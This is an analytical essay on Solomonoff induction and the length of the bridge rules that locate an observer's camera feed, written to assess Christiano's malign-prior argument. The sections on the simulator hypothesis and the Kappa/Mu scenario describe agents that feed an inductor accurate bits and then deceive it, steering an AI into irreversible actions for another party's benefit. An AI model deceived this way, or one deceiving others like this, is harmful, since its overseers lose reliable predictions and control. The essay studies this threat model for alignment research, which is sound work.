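# The Cost of Locating an Observer: Bridge Rules and Solomonoff Induction

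## How the universal prior weighs explanations of a camera feed

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later. It describes an ideal predictor that receives data one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. The theory interests philosophers because it addresses an old problem in Bayesian reasoning, which is how much to believe a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022), the theory's answer is that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief, with simplicity measured by program length.

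Suppose a Solomonoff predictor receives the feed of one camera inside a physical universe. The laws of physics and the universe's initial state describe the universe as a whole, but they don't identify the camera that produces the feed. A full explanation of the feed must therefore include a bridge rule, which specifies where in the universe the feed originates and how the matter there is converted into bits. The bridge rule makes the true explanation longer, and Solomonoff induction gives longer explanations less weight. Several researchers have argued that this penalty is large enough to favour a strange alternative, in which agents in another, simpler universe are writing the feed.

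### Programs, lengths and weights

The inductor is the predictor, and x is the string of bits it has received so far. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal computer U, which can emulate any other computer. In the standard model, U reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes to an output tape that it cannot revise. A program p is a finite string of bits on the input tape, and |p| is its length in bits. The description length of a task, such as printing a certain string or computing a certain physics, is the length of the shortest program that does it on U.

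The universal prior (many writers call it the Solomonoff prior) gives the string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U write an output beginning with x. The formula has a simple reading. Put random bits on the input tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the first n tosses spell out one particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), so M(x) is, roughly, the chance that a randomly programmed computer produces x. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that do not merely extend a shorter program which already produces x. Without that restriction the same success would count again for every string of idle bits that somebody cared to append.

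The inductor predicts that the bit after x will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Some programs write x and then run forever without writing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Neth describes a standard correction, which rescales the two so that the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 sum to 1. The correction does not affect a comparison between two programs that both produce x, because it rescales both by the same factor.

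That comparison is the piece of mathematics on which everything else depends, and it takes two lines. Let p and q be programs whose outputs both begin with x. Each predicted x with certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by 1 and divides it by M(x):

P(p | x) = 2^(−|p|) / M(x) and P(q | x) = 2^(−|q|) / M(x),

P(p | x) / P(q | x) = 2^(|q| − |p|).

Among programs that fit the data so far, the odds depend only on the difference in length, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose a camera with its lens cap on has sent ten zeros. One program prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones. If the first is 20 bits long on U and the second 35 (both figures are invented), the inductor favours the first by 2^15 (32,768) to 1. If the eleventh bit is a 1, the first program no longer fits and its weight falls to zero.

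Since M(x) is a sum over programs, many long programs can together weigh as much as one short program. For example, 1,024 different programs of n + 10 bits have the same total weight as one program of n bits. A hypothesis, in the ordinary sense, usually corresponds to a family of programs that encode the same explanation in slightly different ways, so its weight is the total weight of the family.

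The formula does not include running time. As Xu (2020) points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program that does something 2^10 times may therefore be simpler than one that does it 2^9 − 1 times, because 2^10 is easier to specify. Similarly, a program that computes an entire universe from its first moment is penalized for the length of the description of its laws and starting conditions, but not for the amount of computation.

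All these lengths depend on the choice of U. Any two universal computers assign lengths that agree up to a constant, the size of the program that lets one emulate the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For this reason, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, denies that the phrase "up to a constant" is harmless.

No physical machine could be an inductor of this kind. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose that some computable predictor eventually got every computable sequence right. One could then build a sequence by computing, at each step, the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave one half or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Since nobody can run the inductor to find out which program has the most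 weight for a given camera, people who disagree about this have to estimate the programs' lengths.

Solomonoff induction is attractive because, if some computable process generates the data, its predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg attributes this guarantee to the prior giving every such process positive weight, and doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to it. But the guarantee only concerns predictions in the long run. It doesn't settle how the weight divides, at any given moment, among programs that have all fit the camera feed so far, and program length determines that division.

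### Why a hypothesis must output the feed

In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis about the camera has to be a program that prints the camera's bits, not just a theory of the world, because the sum that defines M(x) includes only programs whose output begins with x.

One program computes the true physics of the universe perfectly and prints the complete state of every region, moment by moment, from the beginning of time. Its output starts with a description of the early universe, which will almost certainly disagree with x within the first few dozen bits, so the program gets zero weight, just like one that prints nonsense. A second program runs the same physics but prints only the camera's bits, starting when the simulated camera begins to operate. Its output matches x, so it keeps its weight, but it needs extra instructions for finding the camera and reading out its bits.

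*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) traces the need for these instructions to the fact that the laws of modern physics give no observer a privileged role. It uses the term bridge rules for whatever translates the fundamental quantities of a physical theory, such as a quantum wavefunction, into observations, such as the values of a camera's pixels. An agent that also acts needs a second translation, from its commands to the motions of its machinery, but a pure predictor needs only the first. The bridge rule for a camera feed consists of an address that locates the feed and a read-out rule that decodes it.

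The requirement comes from the form of the theory and would hold in any universe with impartial laws. The inductor is a Cartesian agent, meaning that all its hypotheses concern its own inputs and outputs, as though it watched the world from outside through a single channel. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because a bridge rule for the dust is about as hard to specify as one for the robot's sensors. The agent can learn which it is only from data.

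### A feed written by somebody else

Some programs that print x may never compute our universe as their basic physics. Xu introduces this possibility with an invented programming language that works like Python, except that every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Writing "print" then takes fifty characters. But Python's exec command runs any program placed in quotation marks, so one can type exec once, in forty characters, and write everything else in ordinary Python. The shortest version of nearly any long program does this. Similarly, the shortest program for a given output may go through an intermediary that at first seems wasteful.

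The simulator hypothesis is one such detour. Take a program that computes another universe with very simple laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The program also specifies a place in that universe, perhaps one cell at regular intervals, and prints what it finds there. Suppose the universe is rich enough for intelligent agents to evolve, and that they have worked out its physics. They can reason that a short program computes their universe, since its laws are simple, and that somebody elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make decisions. They can influence those decisions by putting the right bits in the places where a short program would most naturally read.

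The agents' best plan is to simulate universes like ours, find a camera whose feed informs an important decision, and at first copy its bits faithfully into the chosen place. The program that reads from there keeps matching x, so it keeps its weight. Then, at a moment that suits them, the agents write false bits there instead.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns deceitful need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the deceit is not written in the code. The code contains only the laws of the other universe, its starting state and the place to read from, and the inhabitants form the plan while the program runs. The argument seems right on this point, because the consequences of short laws add no bits to the program, however intricate they are. But it assumes that agents with such a plan would arise and would gain control of a place that is easy to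 specify.

Kosoy and Appel describe a similar scenario for an agent that acts on its beliefs. A superintelligent Cartesian AI, which they call Kappa, operates in our universe. In a purely hypothetical universe, another agent, Mu, simulates Kappa's surroundings so that the simulation becomes the simpler explanation of what Kappa sees, "thanks to simpler bridge rules". Kappa grows confident that it lives in the simulation. Mu then makes the simulation diverge from our reality at a well-chosen point, so that Kappa takes some irreversible step that benefits Mu. Unlike Xu's version, this one requires Kappa to be able to work out in some detail what Mu wants. Xu's inductor only sums over programs, and the agents exert their influence through its predictions.

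### The argument in four premises

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the original argument in a 2016 blog post. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* credits him with it but objects that the argument never made sense. "Malign" has since become the usual word for a prior in which such agents hold much of the weight. Xu restated the argument in an October 2020 post, noting that very little in it was original. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel made the bridge rule central to the argument. In his *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by Solomonoff induction), Appel reports that at first he neither agreed with Kosoy that the attack works through bridge rules nor believed that there was a problem. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously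 but kept many reservations about whether it works.

In the form that gives the bridge rule its full weight, the argument runs as follows.

1. The honest hypothesis, a program that computes the true physics and reads the inductor's data stream out of it, consists of the physics plus a bridge rule.
2. The bridge rule is long.
3. A simulator hypothesis produces the same data stream and avoids most of that length.
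4. Later data do not repay the difference.

If all four hold, then when somebody relies on the inductor for an important decision, it gives most of its weight to programs whose output the simulators control.

The first three premises compare the lengths of two programs. The honest program's length is the length of our physics plus that of the bridge rule. The simulator program's length is the length of the other universe's physics, plus that of the instruction for where to read, plus any further bits needed for the agents there to have settled on this camera. The gap is the first total minus the second. A gap of g bits gives the simulator hypothesis prior odds of 2^g to 1, and by the calculation above, those odds persist as long as both programs fit the feed. If the two sets of physical laws were equally long, they would cancel, and the gap would be the length of the bridge rule minus the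 combined length of the reading instruction and the bits that settle on the camera.

Xu stresses that the simulators' universe need only be simple relative to other programs that predict equally well, not in any absolute sense. A sceptic can therefore accept that bridge rules are very long and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that the simulators' program must include the same information in another form. Someone who thinks that the simulators' program avoids nearly all of this length may also find that there was little to avoid, perhaps because a shorter honest program predicts the feed without specifying a universe and a pointer into it.

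Unlike the earlier premises, Premise 4 concerns what happens after program lengths have set the prior weights. Any false bit that the simulators write removes their program from the sum, and a theorem bounds the inductor's total error by roughly the length of the honest program. The premise holds only if this protection comes too late, or after too much harm, in the decisions that the simulators care about.

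## What a bridge rule must specify

Premise 1 divides the honest hypothesis into the physics and a bridge rule. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, gave that division a formal version. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, starts with a program q that makes U print u, a complete record of the universe in bits. One can picture u as the data file of a very detailed three-dimensional film that starts at the big bang. A second program, s, can read u from an additional tape, and it prints what one observer in that universe observes:

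U(s, u) = o.

Hutter uses a video camera as the observer, so he doesn't have to make an argument about human minds. If q computes the true physics and o begins with x, then q and s together form an honest hypothesis, and s is its bridge rule. When s needs a bit of u that q has not yet written, the computer returns to running q until q writes it. The bridge rule therefore needs no physics of its own, even if the camera appears only after billions of simulated years.

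Hutter argues that some program s must do this job in any computable universe, because filming is a process inside that universe and therefore computable. His argument does not determine how long s must be. Joining q and s into one program takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the pair gets a weight of about 2^(−(|q| + |s|)).

### The parts of the rule

The address starts with the place in the universe and the time at which the camera sends its first bit. Since u is a string, the rule also needs arithmetic to turn coordinates into positions in the string, but Hutter notes that this arithmetic can be very simple. The rule then needs the interval between readings.

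The rule must follow the camera, because the camera moves with the Earth. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so at 30 frames a second the camera moves about a kilometre along the orbit between frames. A rule that kept reading at the camera's first position would soon be reading empty space. The rule could include a formula for the camera's path, which would have to cover the Earth's orbit and rotation and every occasion on which somebody picks the camera up. Alternatively, it could include a tracking routine that finds the camera once and then looks, at each step, for the nearest piece of matter with the same structure. The routine can handle any number of disturbances without making the rule longer, but it needs a definition of "the same structure".

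The read-out rule must first specify the size of the region to examine and how to summarize what is in it. Suppose u records the universe at the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. A pixel three micrometres wide then spans about 2 × 10^29 Planck lengths, so no single entry in u holds its value.

The rule must also specify which physical quantity represents a bit. In a digital camera, light frees electrons in the sensor, and a pixel's brightness corresponds to the number that collect there during the exposure. If the fundamental physics consists of quantum fields, the rule must define "an electron in this region" in terms of those fields, count the electrons, and convert the count to binary.

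A bridge rule must also specify the order of the bits, because the inductor receives a string rather than a picture. This includes which row comes first, how the colours alternate, and which end of each number to print first. If the camera compresses its images before sending them, a rule that reads the sensor must also contain the compression procedure, while a rule that reads the camera's output cable can omit it because the cable already carries the compressed bits as voltages. The length of a bridge rule therefore depends on where in the chain of equipment it reads, and rules that read where the shortest rule suffices get the most weight.

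### A hard drive in the Game of Life

The difference between laws and bridge rules is easier to see in a universe with very simple laws. Paul Christiano has used Conway's Game of Life to show it, with a dataset on a hard drive in place of a live camera feed. Even in a Life grid large enough to contain a planet, people and computers, the only law is that a cell is live in the next generation if it has exactly three live neighbours now, or if it is live now and has two. A program that applies this law counts each cell's live neighbours and writes its new state, which takes very few instructions and prints nothing.

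The simplest way to make the program print something is to attach an output to a step it already takes. For example, it could print a 0 each time it updates a cell with three live neighbours. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, but the output is a log of events all over the grid. Christiano argues that no addition of this kind produces anything close to the contents of the drive. To print those, the program needs something like the following.

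1. A counter, which lets the simulation run silently until the generation in which the drive holds the data.
2. The grid coordinates of the first recorded bit.
3. A correction for movement. A pattern in Life travels when the law rebuilds it a little further along, so the drive occupies different cells at different times. If the planet orbits a star, the correction has to follow a curve.
4. A test for magnetization. A hard drive stores a bit as the direction in which a tiny patch of material is magnetized. In the Life universe, such a patch would be an enormous block of flickering cells, and its direction would be some statistical property of the whole block. The program needs the size of the block and a procedure for computing that property.
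5. A convention for which direction means 1, a path from each patch to the next, and a decoder, since real drives store data in an encoded form with extra bits for correcting errors.

The program that only updates cells needs none of these. Christiano concedes that Life is an unnatural physics for short programs on a Turing machine to produce, and that our own physics is nothing like it. He thinks a realistic example would make the point stronger. This seems plausible at least for the read-out rule, because a quantum field is further removed from a bit on a drive than a grid of on-off cells is. The example shows that a bridge rule requires additions to the program, but not how long they are.

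### Charging for the interpretation

The idea of counting such additions as part of an explanation's length dates to January 1999, on a mailing list about the hypothesis that every possible universe exists. Its members were debating when a physical system carries out a computation or contains a mind. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, objected that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information. Three days later Wei Dai, a programmer known for his cryptographic software, posted what seems to be the first version of an answer, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

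Hal Finney, another member of the list, explained Dai's proposal in 2005. Take a particular moment of someone's experience and write down the brain activity behind it in some fixed format, as a string. One program, of n bits, creates a universe. An interpretation program, of m bits, takes the whole output of the first program as its input and prints the string. The universe then contributes

2^(−(n + m))

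to the weight of that moment, and the moment's total weight is the sum of the contributions of all the universes that contain it. For the length of the interpretation program in a universe about as large as the visible one, Finney's guess was under 1,000 bits. This is the same division as Hutter's, with n for the length of q and m for the length of s.

The proposal became the core of a theory called UDASSA, which Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, described as the universal distribution plus the "absolute self selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior applied to strings that describe anything, including universes and observers. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a slice of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The assumption is that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments.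 The universal distribution gives the probability of drawing each one.

UDASSA thus addresses the question of who one is, whereas an inductor only predicts what its data stream will do next. One odd consequence, noted on the wiki page *UDASSA*, is that if one of two people on Earth takes k fewer bits to locate than the other, that person's experiences get 2^k times the weight, although nothing else distinguishes them. Dai argued against the theory in 2007 and moved to an approach in which decisions do not depend on such probabilities. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney and Dai (2007) disputed how a person should choose when there are 91 copies of that person under one outcome and a single copy under the other. The result of that dispute does not affect the weight 2^(−(n + m)) for an inductor, because that weight follows from the definition of M(x) and needs no assumption about random draws.

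### Programs that contain everything

A program that counts in binary forever (1, 10, 11, 100, and so on) is one of the shortest there are, and it eventually prints every finite pattern, including any camera feed and any description of a brain. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, reported that several people had noticed the uncomfortable implication that we are probably products of such a program. Dai's proposal avoids this implication by counting the length of the interpretation as well as the length of the program.

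A patternless feed of one million bits, with a 1 added in front, is a number of 1,000,001 bits, which the counter will eventually reach. To find it, the interpretation program needs the number's place in the sequence, which is the number itself. The interpretation program must therefore contain about a million bits, so the counter and interpretation program together have no advantage over a program that quotes the feed. If the feed does have a pattern, as when a camera's lens cap is on, its place in the sequence also has a short description, but then a short program could have printed the feed without counting.

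The general reason is that a universe program and an interpretation program, once joined, are a single program that prints x. Their combined length can't be less than the description length of x, apart from a constant c for the joining:

n + m ≥ K(x) − c,

where K(x) is the description length of x. When n is tiny, m has to make up nearly all of K(x). A physics in which cameras form and record their surroundings can do better than the counter on m because the physics itself does much of the work of producing the feed.

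A crystal raises the same problem inside an ordinary universe. Its atoms vibrate, and someone free to choose which vibrations to count can find any pattern in them, including the activity of a conscious brain. Suppose the interpretation program takes the atoms in order and prints 0 for a movement to the left and 1 for a movement to the right. The output is noise, and to turn it into x the program needs a list of which bits to flip. Since the vibrations have no connection with x, the list requires about one bit for every bit of x. The program could store x directly in about the same space, without using the crystal.

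*Computability of consciousness*, a mailing-list message from March 1999, contains a good objection to this method. Description lengths are definite only up to a constant, so one could invent a special "measuring engine" for which the writer's couch maps very simply onto Einstein's brain. Lengths do depend on U, but such an engine would have to contain the information about the brain. Someone who fixes U before the camera has sent anything can't build in the bits it will send, so the trick requires hindsight. Another objection in the message is that the method yields only a number, never a verdict on whether a system really has a given mind. That may be a defect in a theory of consciousness, but an inductor needs only the number.

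*UDASSA* uses a case from the computer scientist Andy Drucker, by way of Scott Aaronson, to distinguish unreadable data from data that only look unreadable. A computer simulates a brain while working entirely on encrypted data, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the machine appears to be shuffling random strings. Yet the interpretation program can be fairly short. It needs the addresses of the key and the computer, plus a decryption routine, so that it can copy the key and decrypt the computer's data. Destroying the key doesn't make the program much longer, since it can read the key from an earlier moment in the record of the universe. With a crystal or a brick wall, no key ever existed in the universe, so the program has to supply one. The same reasoning applies to a camera feed on an encrypted drive.

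### Theories of everything with the observer included

Hutter holds that a theory of everything is incomplete until it includes a program that locates the observer, and that without one it may be a "theory of nothing". Among physical theories that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest sum of the two lengths, Length(q) + Length(s).

Hutter's simplest example concerns the planets. The old geocentric model described the sky as it looks from Earth, so its bridge rule was short, but the model needed many fitted parameters. The heliocentric model is much simpler, but its bridge rule has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fitted the tables of the year 1600 perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if its simplicity saved more bits than the conversion added. The heliocentric model is also more accurate,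 which gives it a further advantage because Hutter penalizes a theory for each observation it gets wrong.

His other candidates follow the same pattern.

| Candidate | The theory alone | What its bridge rule or extra specification adds | Standing on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model of particle physics plus gravity | Roughly 20,000 bytes as a simple program, perhaps a tenth of that at its shortest | A location within one universe | Among the best |
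| String theory | More elegant laws | A choice of how the extra dimensions fold up, then a location | About equal to the standard model |
| A multiverse that runs every program | Very short | The program for our universe, then a location in it | Slightly worse than the best ordinary theory |
| All binary numbers in one endless string | Almost nothing | A record of our entire universe | The worst |

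The multiverse of all programs contains our universe, if our universe is computable, but picking it out requires the program that physicists were looking for in the first place. Hutter concludes that there is no sharp line between a universe and a multiverse, because in both cases a larger world leaves more for the bridge rule to specify.

He considers the number of bits needed to locate an observer within our own universe tiny compared with modern cosmology's gain in predictive power. But his estimate covers only the observer's address, meaning the star, the planet and the person. His formal definition also includes the observer's powers of perception in s, and he doesn't estimate how many bits those take.

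By contrast, Kosoy and Appel think in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics. If Hutter's lower guess of about 16,000 bits for the laws is right, the bridge rule would have to be longer than that. An address of Hutter's kind would account for very little of this length, so nearly all of it would have to come from the read-out rule. Neither side has written out such a rule. On present evidence, their disagreement over the length of bridge rules is mostly about how many instructions it takes to get from quantum fields to pixels.

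Kosoy and Appel also argue that a Cartesian agent's prior is biased, because physics has no privileged observer. People favour simple hypotheses because they expect the world to follow simple laws, but a Cartesian agent's prior depends on the simplicity of the laws and the bridge rule together. This makes some absurd hypotheses relatively simple. For example, if somebody throws a towel over the camera, all its pixels go black. That condition is complicated to describe in terms of particles, but a program that already computes the pixels can test for it in a few instructions. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever the pixels go black is therefore only slightly more complex than one in which they don't, so the agent starts out quite uncertain about what a towel will do. Kosoy and Appel's formalism aims to remove this bias by dropping the Cartesian framework.

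### Many copies of the same data

Cosmologists found a related gap in their theories without using program lengths. In a large enough universe, exact copies of everything we know will probably exist in other places. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, call this data D₀ and include in it every record and memory that humanity has. A theory T may make what they call third-person predictions, which describe what happens next at each copy of D₀. But *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) says such a theory "has no notion of 'we' or 'us'". T doesn't specify which copy we are, so if the copies have different futures, we can't use T to predict what we will see.

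The missing ingredient is what Srednicki and Hartle call a xerographic distribution, ξ, which assigns to each copy A a probability ξ_A that we are that copy. The probability that we will observe some result is then the sum, over all copies, of ξ_A times the probability that T gives to the result at copy A. In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) show that the difficulty arises even in a finite, classical and fully deterministic universe whose laws and initial state we know exactly, so quantum theory is not its source. They conclude that observations test T only as part of the pair (T, ξ).

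A toy model shows the role of ξ. A universe goes through 100 cycles, each red or blue, and observers may arise in any cycle. One theory holds that all the cycles are red, the other that only 20 are. We see red. If there are enough cycles, both theories make it nearly certain that somebody sees red, so the fact that red was seen somewhere favours neither. If we also assume that we are equally likely to be any of the observers, our seeing red favours the all-red theory by a factor of 100/20, or 5. If we assume only that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who see red, this factor disappears.

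A xerographic distribution does less than a bridge rule. It assigns probabilities to the copies of D₀ but assumes a way to recognize those copies in the physics, which the read-out rule provides. It corresponds most closely to the address. Srednicki and Hartle give the pair (T, ξ) a prior that is the product of a prior for T and a prior for ξ, and *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) calls their independence a crucial assumption. The weight 2^(−(n + m)) also splits into a factor for the physics and a factor for the bridge rule, but the two are not independent, because the length of an address depends on the physics it points into.

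The universal prior in fact implies a particular xerographic distribution. Suppose that one n-bit physics contains several copies of the camera, all with the same feed so far, and that the bridge rule for copy A has m_A bits. By the odds formula for programs that fit the data, the share of the weight that goes to copy A, among these programs, is

ξ_A = 2^(−m_A) / Σ_B 2^(−m_B),

where the sum runs over all the copies. The length of the physics cancels. A copy whose bridge rule is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight, however similar the two cameras are.

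This distribution gives a definite answer to a problem that Srednicki and Hartle settle by assumption. In some cosmologies, random fluctuations go on forever and occasionally produce a "Boltzmann brain", a short-lived system with our exact data and a false memory of a past. These brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so a uniform ξ predicts that our next moments will be chaotic. They aren't, which counts heavily against that combination of T and ξ. Srednicki and Hartle keep the theory and set ξ to zero, or nearly so, for Boltzmann brains, as a working assumption that further observations can support. When weights depend on address length, the brains' rarity matters much more than their number. Addresses in the late universe share a limited total weight, and almost all of them lead to empty space, so the brains together get only a minute fraction of it. An ordinary camera near the beginning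 of the universe has a short address and should outweigh them all.

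## Whether physics plus a pointer is the shortest honest program

Under Premise 1, the honest hypothesis is physics plus a bridge rule. Hutter's construction shows that a truthful program of this form exists, but a shorter truthful program might print the same feed. In that case, physics plus a bridge rule would be longer than necessary, and the simulators would have less of an advantage than the argument implies.

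### A world and a claw

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the usual picture "world and claw". The universal computer simulates a world in its working memory, then extracts what one observer sees, like an arcade claw lifting out a prize. Carlsmith separates two assumptions in this picture and has doubts about both. The work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs for an observer's data really do simulate a world and extract the data from it. The input-tape assumption is that the program's text also divides into bits that code for the world and bits that code for the claw. The work-tape assumption could hold without the input-tape one, because the same bits might serve both purposes.

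Adding the length of the physics to the length of the bridge rule relies on the input-tape assumption. Carlsmith illustrates how that assumption could fail with a claw that treats the world's own program as a coordinate and reads whatever is at that spot. An observer there would need almost no address. But by a standard counting argument, no coding scheme can shorten more than about one address in 2^k by k bits, so only about one camera in a thousand could save even ten bits this way. The read-out rule has more room to share code with the physics, since a routine that the physics already uses for electrons might also help to count them in a pixel. One can allow for this by defining the bridge rule's length as the number of bits a program needs beyond those for the physics.

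The work-tape assumption matters more, and Carlsmith found little explicit argument for it. Dai called it "probably true". Finney "strongly suspected" that most of an observer's weight comes from two-part programs, because each part can be small compared with a program that has all the information about one observer built in. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney 2005), he also guessed that no other program so short could produce a pattern as complex as an observer's experience. Christiano told Carlsmith that he did not endorse the picture in any straightforward sense, although some readers had taken it from his posts.

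Carlsmith reconstructs two arguments for the assumption. The first is that Solomonoff induction will favour programs that describe observers in an external world, because being such observers is the simplest explanation of our experience. Carlsmith replies that he is more confident that he lives in an external world than that this is the simplest explanation of his experience. The second is that Solomonoff induction will favour these programs because we do live in an external world and the method converges on the truth. Carlsmith suspects that this begs the question. The second argument also has a technical gap, because the convergence theorem is about predictions, not program lengths.

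His general worry is that people draw conclusions about all possible programs after comparing only the few that come to mind. This is reasonable, but one can at least work out how long the obvious alternatives are.

### Storing the data or simulating a part

The crudest alternative is a program that quotes the feed, and for a short feed this is the best program. Hutter gives the example of a 28-bit string that looks like coin tosses but is the start of π in binary. Quoting those 28 bits takes less space than a program that computes π, but the quotation grows by one bit for each further digit, while the π program stays the same length. A quoted camera feed grows in the same way. At 10 million bits a second, roughly the rate of a television signal, a year of feed comes to about 3 × 10^14 bits. Quoting also doesn't help predict the next bit, since programs that quote the past can continue in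 any way.

A more interesting alternative is to simulate the observer without the universe. Finney (1999), in *Information content of the brain*, estimated how many bits this would take for a human being who lives 70 years. The simulator for the neurons would take at most a few hundred megabytes, which he treated as negligible. But an isolated brain has no surroundings, so the program must store everything the person will ever see, hear, touch, smell and taste. Finney took the 10^7 bits a second of a television signal, multiplied by ten for human vision and by five to include the other senses, and got 5 × 10^8 bits a second. Over 70 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds, the table of inputs comes to 10^18 bits.

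Finney compared this with a program that computes the universe and then finds the brain by searching for a match to a stored template. He thought that the laws of physics would take a few megabytes, or even kilobytes, and that the smooth distribution of matter after the Big Bang would also take little space to describe, so the template would account for most of the program's length. By one estimate, the synapses of the cerebral cortex hold 10^13 bits, which would make the universe program about 100,000 times shorter than the one for the isolated brain. But a record of every molecule in the brain would take 2 × 10^27 bits. On that figure, the two programs would be about equally long, because both have to contain the brain's state and everything else is negligible beside it. Finney considered the higher figure far more detailed than necessary and concluded that a program for a real universe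 was the shorter way to produce a mind.

The tie disappears for a camera. A camera has very little internal state to store, and the bridge rule needs only enough information to find the camera. Simulating the camera alone is also pointless, because the light entering the lens carries more information than the sensor records, so a table of that light would be longer than the feed.

In 2022 Charlie Steiner set out to show that the universal prior is harmless, but changed his mind while doing the calculations. He made a similar comparison with lower figures. He assumed 10^7 bits of sensory signals a second, or about 10^16 bits over 80 years, and considered a program that simulates only the Earth. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, and Steiner estimated that describing their state would take about one bit each, perhaps less because many are in regular crystals. A program that begins with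 this description would be about 10^35 times as long as the data it is supposed to compress.

Steiner concluded that the program should compute the whole universe. A whole can have a much shorter description than one of its parts. A direct description of the Earth's present state would have to specify the position of every grain of sand. A program that starts from simple laws and a nearly uniform beginning computes those positions, so they add nothing to its length. Steiner guessed that the universe might take only a few hundred bits to describe, well below Hutter's lower guess of 16,000, though the difference is negligible beside 10^16 bits. Steiner expected the pointer to be the longest part of the program, because of quantum branching.

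A compromise would be to compute only a small region with simple starting conditions, which would leave fewer places to point to. But the program must also account for whatever enters the region from outside. If the region stops at the outer planets, a camera aimed at the night sky still records starlight, so the program must store that light or compute the stars.

### Laws centred on the observer

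Steiner was about 85% confident in his conclusion. His main reservation was that somebody might find a clever way to write the laws of physics centered on the observer, which would make the truthful program shorter.

Hutter gives the example of a young child who believes that it is the centre of the world. Location is trivial for the child, since it is always at the coordinates (0, 0, 0). A program could do the same for a camera by measuring all distances from the lens. The bridge rule would no longer need an address, but the program would have to describe the universe's initial state from the point that will become the camera billions of years later. The early universe was nearly uniform and had no landmark there, so picking out the point would take about as many bits as the address did. The laws would also become more complicated, because the camera turns with the Earth and, in its coordinates,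 the whole sky rotates once a day.

A program shorter than physics plus a pointer would need laws that generate the camera's surroundings and little else, somewhat as a video game draws only what the player can see. These laws would have to reproduce the weather, the conversation of anyone who walked past, and the results of every physics experiment the camera filmed. A game does this by storing a model of each object, and those models would quickly take more code than the laws of physics.

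The success of ordinary physics is evidence against this kind of shortcut. If the shortest program for a feed had the camera built into its laws, we would expect the feed to contain regularities that depend on the camera, such as objects that behave differently when they leave the frame. Physicists have instead found that the same equations describe a pendulum in the room and the light from a distant galaxy, and those equations contain no observer. Footage a camera takes of itself is also evidence. If somebody opens the casing in front of a mirror, the picture shows a lens and a sensor whose ordinary physical operation would produce exactly this picture. This agreement follows automatically in a program that computes the world, whereas a program that generates the feed directly would need to build it in.

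This evidence is limited, though, because scientists share one physics among billions of observers and don't normally count the bits that locate each of them. An inductor with a single feed must count the bits of both the physics and the bridge rule for that one feed. A trick that saved a million bits for one camera and was useless for every other would never appear in a physics journal, yet it would raise the weight of the truthful explanation by a factor of 2^1,000,000. Hutter doesn't rule this out. He assumes an objective world, independent of any particular observer, and suggests only that one might try to argue for it if the best pair of programs turned out to contain a non-trivial physics. The physicist Markus Müller instead starts his theory from the observer's data, without assuming an external world.

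### Rules that cover part of the feed

A program might also work without modeling a world by using regularities that cover only some of the bits. If the camera's view includes a digital clock, for example, a short rule can predict the clock's digits but nothing else in the picture.

Solomonoff induction does learn such rules. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, considered a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The whole sequence need not come from a computable process, so Solomonoff's original theorem doesn't apply. They proved that the probability Solomonoff induction assigns to the correct repeated bits still converges to 1. They also proved the same for any partial pattern a program can compute, provided the program always outputs either a prediction or a signal that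 it has none. The result depends on the standard rescaling of the probabilities of 0 and 1, without which Solomonoff induction can fail even on the repeated bits.

The known guarantees for partial rules are much weaker than those for complete theories. If a program of k bits computes the entire feed, the inductor's errors add up to at most about 0.7k plus a constant. For a partial pattern, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, bounded the sum of the squared errors by a constant times k^4 × 2^(2k). With k = 100, the first bound is about 70 plus a constant, and the second is about 10^68 times an unknown constant. They do not know whether a better bound exists, but they showed that for some patterns the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. They also noted that the 2011 proof relies on a result taken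 from private communication. Their bound gives the same convergence without that result, because errors must tend to zero if the sum of their squares is bounded.

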